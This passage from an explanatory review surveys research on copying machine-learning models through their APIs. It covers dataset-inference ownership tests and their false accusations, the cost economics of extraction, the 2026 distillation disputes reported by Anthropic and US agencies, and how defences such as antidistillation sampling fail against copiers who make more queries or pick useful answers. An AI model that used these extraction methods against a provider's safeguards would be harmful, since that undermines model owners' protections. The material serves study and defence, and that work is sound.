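I(v, s) = H(v) + H(s) − H(v, s)

The researchers rescaled this so that an untrained network scores 0 and the victim compared with itself scores 1. Shuffling hardly affects the score, but the score separates copies from other encoders poorly. For the house-number victim, copies made with 50,000 queries scored 0.94 to 0.96, while unrelated encoders trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 both scored 0.90. A copy made with 10,000 queries scored only 0.69. Any cutoff low enough to catch that copy would also flag the two unrelated encoders. The researchers blame the approximation they used to estimate entropy.

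### Could the test accuse an innocent company?

All the independent encoders in these experiments were trained on different datasets from the victim's. In a real dispute, the accused is more likely to be a competitor with similar data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined this case for the original test on classifiers in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* and found that the test produced false accusations.

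Part of their argument is mathematical. In the linear model, with m training examples and k revealed images, they put the probability of a false accusation at

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 10 and m = 50,000, this is about 49% with 10 revealed images and still 31% with 10,000. The calculation assumes a fixed threshold halfway between the scores expected for a stolen and an innocent model. The real test uses a t-test, which allows for chance variation, so the formula probably overstates the problem.

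Their experiment is harder to dismiss. They split CIFAR10's training images into two random halves, trained the victim on one and an independent classifier on the other, and ran the original code. With ten private images, the test gave the independent classifier a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, falsely indicating that it was copied. Revealing more images strengthened this false result. Maini and colleagues missed the problem because they trained their independent model on the same public images that the test used for comparison. *Holmes* (2025) reports that the original test also falsely indicated copying between image classifiers fine-tuned independently from different starting models.

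The argument does not carry over directly to encoders because the newer test has no decision boundaries and no regression model trained on the victim's behavior. If the owner separated the private and test images at random, an independent encoder has seen neither set, so its results on the two should not differ systematically, even if its own training data came from the same source. False accusations should then stay near the 5% that the threshold allows. This depends on the random split. The researchers had to mix and redivide the house-number dataset because its official training and test sets differ. An owner who did not set aside a random sample before training may have no valid test set, which weakens the claim that dataset inference works for any existing encoder.

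In *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) used five self-supervised methods to train encoders on CIFAR10. They treated one half of the dataset as the owner's data and trained independent encoders on the other half. The encoder test correctly flagged none of the independent encoders, whose p-values ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, but it flagged only four of the 20 encoders trained on the owner's images. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it flagged only 30% of the encoders trained on the owner's data. It flagged none of the ten encoders trained on the full ImageNet.

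These encoders had trained on the owner's images directly, which should leave a stronger trace than copying through an API. One result conflicts sharply with the 2022 paper. Dziedzic and colleagues reported a p-value of 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁴ for an ImageNet encoder trained with the SimSiam method, while Xie and colleagues got 0.56 for another encoder with the same design and training method. Dziedzic and colleagues tuned their settings on the victim encoder, which may explain part of the gap. At the least, the test is hard to reproduce, and it flags so few encoders that its lack of false positives is less reassuring.

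Even a correct positive result shows only that the suspect learned from the owner's data, not that anyone copied the encoder. In the largest experiment, the "private" data was ImageNet, which many researchers have downloaded, and an encoder trained honestly on ImageNet should test positive. Szyller and colleagues note that two companies can also buy similar data from the same vendor. Similar data is a smaller problem for encoders than identical data, but a large encoder trained on public web images may share many of the same training images with its rivals.

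Another obstacle is that the arbitrator needs access to the private images, the suspect encoder and a matching test set. For CIFAR10, the researchers used the entire training set, half to fit the mixture and half for the comparison. The calculation requires only vectors, so an owner could in principle run it through the suspect's API, but would then have to send the private images to the alleged thief.

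### Later ownership tests

Xie and colleagues proposed a test that uses far fewer images. The owner gives the suspect encoder altered versions of the owner's images and of unseen images, and measures how much more alike the vectors are for the owner's images. The owner then compares this gap with the gap for an encoder that never trained on the data. In their experiments, the test was right about every encoder on CIFAR10 and ImageNette. On ImageNet, it caught all ten encoders using 0.1% of the training images. One check took 293 seconds, compared with 10,014 for the 2022 test.

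They tested encoders trained or fine-tuned on the owner's data but not copies made through an API, so the method's value against model extraction is unknown. The method also has an adjustable setting that enlarges the gap, which they set to 10,000 for CIFAR10, 1 for ImageNet and 0.1 for ImageNette. They acknowledge that this setting affects the result, and an accuser who can choose it freely has too much influence over the verdict. The method also fails on encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, for which *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (2025) proposes a separate test.

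Watermarks can lead to false accusations too. For comparison, Xie and colleagues marked a small part of a dataset and tested encoders for the mark's effect. The test detected every encoder trained on the marked data, but it also gave p-values below 0.05 for 9 of 18 encoders that had not been trained on it.

These errors all happened with honest accusers. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can win against independent models under common schemes for proving ownership, by preparing adversarial examples and presenting them as evidence. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates similar false claims against three other methods. An owner could exploit the encoder test more simply by supplying unusual test images, which would fit the mixture badly whatever the encoder had learned and so make almost any encoder look copied. Dziedzic and colleagues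 propose that the arbitrator make the random split, but this has to happen before the owner trains the encoder.

Papernot and Dziedzic later worked with Maini and Hengrui Jia on a version for language models. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines many membership tests that are too weak to use alone, which could help a writer find out whether a company trained a model on their books. The method needs comparison texts that come from the same source but that the model has never seen, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that these may be impossible to get.

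## Whether copying saves the attacker anything

Defending a model against copying is worthwhile only if copying it costs less than building one. Most research on model extraction assumes that it does. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024), on which Papernot was senior author, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues tested this assumption on classifiers. They concluded that the practical threat is often exaggerated, because the copier's costs are comparable to the owner's. They list papers whose attacks depend on the copier already having suitable data, including two of Papernot's own, the 2019 paper on accuracy and fidelity and the 2022 paper on encoders.

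### Counting the costs

Suppose the owner trains on n examples, paying p to label each one and c to collect it. The copier sends n_a queries, paying p_a for each answer and c_a to collect each input. Copying saves money when

n · (p + c) > n_a · (p_a + c_a)

The researchers compared the costs of copying and labeling for CIFAR10, assuming that its 60,000 images could be collected from the web for free. They estimated that labeling the images cost the owner $2,400. The data-free attack, which Papernot helped develop in 2021, uses 20 million queries, so it breaks even at $0.00012 per query and loses money at any higher price. An attacker who has 3,000 in-distribution images, 5% of the dataset, and queries only those breaks even at $0.80 per query.

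The paper first gives the price of labeling CIFAR10 as $2,000 with Google and $2,400 (four cents an image) with Amazon, but then attributes the $2,400 to Google. With Google's price of $2,000, the break-even points fall to $0.0001 and about $0.67, which does not change the argument.

More seriously, the $0.80 figure compares the cost of a full-quality model with the cost of a copy made from 5% of the data, and even 10% gave a much worse model in the paper's own experiments. It is also the wrong price for a copier to use. Amazon would label those 3,000 images for $120, or four cents each, so if the victim's answers are no better than ordinary labels, the copier gains only when a query costs less than that.

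### What the copier must already have

Shafran and colleagues tested how good the victim's answers are by training a copy on them. They gave the copier a random share of the victim's own training data to use as queries. The victim returned a probability for every class, which favors the copier. They ran the test on CIFAR10 and MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

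| Model | CIFAR10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, 10% of the training data | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| Copy, 50% of the training data | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim | 95.54% | 83.64% |

On CIFAR10, a copier with a tenth of the data ends up 16 points behind. The gap is smaller on MNLI, perhaps because the victim there was trained further from BERT, a public encoder that a copier can also start from.

The researchers then let the copier add out-of-distribution queries, such as random noise or photographs from other datasets, until the total matched the size of the original training set. On CIFAR10, this raised accuracy by up to 50 points for a copier with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4 points for a copier with half of it. Choosing the queries more carefully probably wouldn't add much. The researchers cite work on active learning, which looks for the most useful examples to label, and the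 best methods in that work gain at most 7% on CIFAR10 with 5% of the data.

They also trained copies on the same images using the victim's probabilities, the victim's top label alone, or the true label. The copies were almost equally accurate, and with 30% of the data they learned at the same speed. The researchers therefore call the victim a labeling oracle, meaning that it only provides labels for data the copier already has.

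An attacker using MixMatch needed only 250 queries to copy a house-number classifier. The attacker already had the training images, and 250 true labels at four cents each would have cost $10. Proof of work barely delays such an attacker, but by this estimate, copying also saves the attacker little.

The finding is weaker for a copier with very little data. With 1% of the CIFAR10 training data plus random noise, the copy reached 26.43% from labels and 47.24% from probabilities. With 10% of the data, probabilities added only 1.25 points. Unrelated photographs helped more than noise did. A copier who had 500 CIFAR10 images and filled the rest of the query budget with photographs of house numbers reached 75.33%, less than four points below a copier who used only 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Those photographs are free to download, so the first copier avoided collecting most of the CIFAR10 data but made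 ten times as many queries.

### A victim with useless answers outside its domain

An attacker can use pictures of house numbers to copy a model that recognizes cats and trucks, because the model's behavior on one kind of image is related to its behavior on another. The paper illustrates this with a classifier whose decision boundary is the line y = αx, where only inputs with x between 20 and 80 matter. Two points anywhere on the line are enough to find α. The owner can bend the boundary outside that range without changing the classifier's useful behavior. If the boundary follows a different line on each side, a copier who doesn't know the range has to learn five numbers and needs at least six points. With two extra lines on each side, this rises to nine numbers and ten points.

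The researchers altered real classifiers in a similar way. The altered version returned the victim's normal answer when the victim was confident about an input, and an invented answer otherwise. Similar inputs got similar invented answers, so a copier could not easily recognize them as false. Comparing copies of the altered victim with copies of the original shows how much a copier learns from answers to inputs outside the victim's domain.

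The extra queries helped the attacker much less against the altered victim. The copy's accuracy fell toward that of a copy made with only in-distribution data, and sometimes below it. It fell less on MNLI when the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences or strings of real words, which resemble the task's own text.

Shafran and colleagues conclude from this that a copier cannot save on both data and queries unless the model's answers to out-of-distribution inputs are informative. An ordinary model's answers often are, as the copy with 75.33% accuracy shows. The experiment therefore explains why easily obtained images work, but doesn't show that they fail against models in normal use. An owner who deployed the alteration would also give false answers to any honest customer whose input the model is uncertain about.

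One of the paper's supporting figures depends mostly on how the researchers scaled the model's confidence. They estimated that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of falling within the CIFAR10 model's domain, defined as the inputs on which the model is more than 90% confident. But they had first adjusted the model to be less confident. Without that adjustment, 59% of random inputs met the same threshold.

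### When true labels are no substitute

The researchers acknowledge that copying can save money where labels are expensive, as in medicine. If a specialist has to read each scan, a label costs far more than four cents, and querying a rival's model could avoid most of that expense. The attacker would still have to obtain the scans.

They also leave fidelity out, on the grounds that attacks aiming for exact agreement need far more queries. The labeling-oracle finding therefore applies only to attackers who want a copy that does the task well. Someone who copies a model in order to fool it wants to learn its mistakes, which true labels do not contain. The attacker's goal also matters for language models. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks under matched conditions and found that their ranking depended on the metric,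 including whether it measured the copy's ability or its agreement with the victim.

Encoders fit the cost argument less well than classifiers do. No labeling service sells an encoder's vectors, and copying from vectors worked better than copying from labels in Dziedzic and colleagues' test. On the other hand, the owner of a self-supervised encoder pays nothing for labels either. With p at zero, the owner's side of the inequality shrinks to the cost of collecting data. That leaves out the cost of training, which is small for CIFAR10 but can be the largest item for a big encoder. Writing T for the owner's training cost and T_a for the copier's, the condition becomes

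n · c + T > n_a · (p_a + c_a) + T_a

Tamber and colleagues copied two commercial text encoders for under $300. A 2020 estimate put the cost of a large BERT model at a million dollars. If the encoders' owners spent close to that, copying saved nearly all of it, even allowing for the copies' lower scores.

### Language models and the disputes of 2026

A language model's answers can be worth far more than class labels. For a hard programming task, the equivalent of a true label is a solution written by a skilled programmer, which costs far more than four cents. A language model can therefore be worth querying even if the attacker uses it only to label data. In its February report, Anthropic described a similar case, in which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against set criteria to provide rewards for training its own model.

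Anthropic wrote that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. It gave no figures for the cost of either approach, but it reported over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. The total is less than the 20 million queries used in the data-free attack on a ten-class image classifier, so the counts alone are weak evidence of what the companies gained. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, also calls quantity a crude measure. It notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem in itself.

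MiniMax's behavior is better evidence that the answers were valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company is unlikely to do that for data it could easily get elsewhere, but this doesn't show how much MiniMax saved.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, it had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The number of China-based laboratories it accused had risen from three to seven, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*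 (2026).

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the claim about cost the same month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and reports that it significantly shortens development and reduces spending. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. Shafran and colleagues also recommend counting data as a cost, but the agencies don't estimate that cost either. Most of the models they list as distilled by DeepSeek, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek published its figure in December 2024, so they cannot have supplied data for that training run.

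Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusations in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99 percent. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A reduction of that size should make copying much less attractive, but the figure measures the amount of data taken, not its value. It may also miss conversations that distillers buy from third parties,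 which Martindale describes as hard to stop.

Hiding the reasoning may not remove all of its value either. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the reasoning summaries that commercial models provide, and the students still gained some ability.

### How strong a copier to assume

A defense can make copying unprofitable for one copier and hardly inconvenience another. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that every test of a defense should therefore specify three things about the copier:

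- the query budget Q, the total number of calls to the model
- the data budget D, the number of different prompts the copier has
- the interface profile, meaning what the API lets users send, how the provider processes the answers, and what it returns

Shafran and colleagues' inequality uses one number, n_a, for both queries and inputs. With separate budgets of Q queries and D inputs, the copier's cost before training is Q · p_a + D · c_a. The distinction matters for language models because good prompts are expensive to produce, while repeating a prompt costs only the price of another answer.

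Libon and colleagues applied the framework to antidistillation sampling, a defense that changes a model's choice of words so that other models learn less from its answers. In the original evaluation, the defense reduced a student model's accuracy by about 40% and the protected model's own accuracy by 20%. That evaluation assumed the copier asked each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once and trained on the answers unchanged. When the copier made at least twice as many queries about the same problems, the three mildest settings of the defense lost nearly all their effect. Changing one feature of the interface weakened the defense further.

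They recommend allowing the copier at least as many queries as an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the weakened model. They also want budgets to reflect the copier's next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch, the comparison Shafran and colleagues make. But they count the copier's own computation as free because the provider cannot control it. That assumption is sensible for testing a defense, but an estimate of whether copying saves money has to include that computation.

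Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a game between a model's owner and a copier. The owner changes the model's outputs to make them less useful for training, but must stay within a distance ε of the original model so that customers don't suffer. The copier then concentrates on the most useful outputs, within a limit ρ. If v is an output's value for training, the owner wants to minimize the average v of the copier's best possible selection.

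Most earlier tests correspond to ρ = 0, a passive student that learns equally from every answer. When the researchers tested leading defenses against adaptive students, which give more weight to useful answers, accuracy on mathematics problems was roughly 50% higher than with passive students. They regard this as a lower bound on what leaks, because their adaptive students sent no additional queries.

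Defenses also slow down the owner's model. On school mathematics problems, the leading defense had an overhead of about 2.9 times the model's normal running time, compared with 1.6 times for a simpler defense that the researchers propose. The leading defense looked clearly stronger under passive testing, but it lost much of that advantage against adaptive students. An owner who relied on the passive results could therefore accept the longer running time for protection that a determined copier would largely undo.
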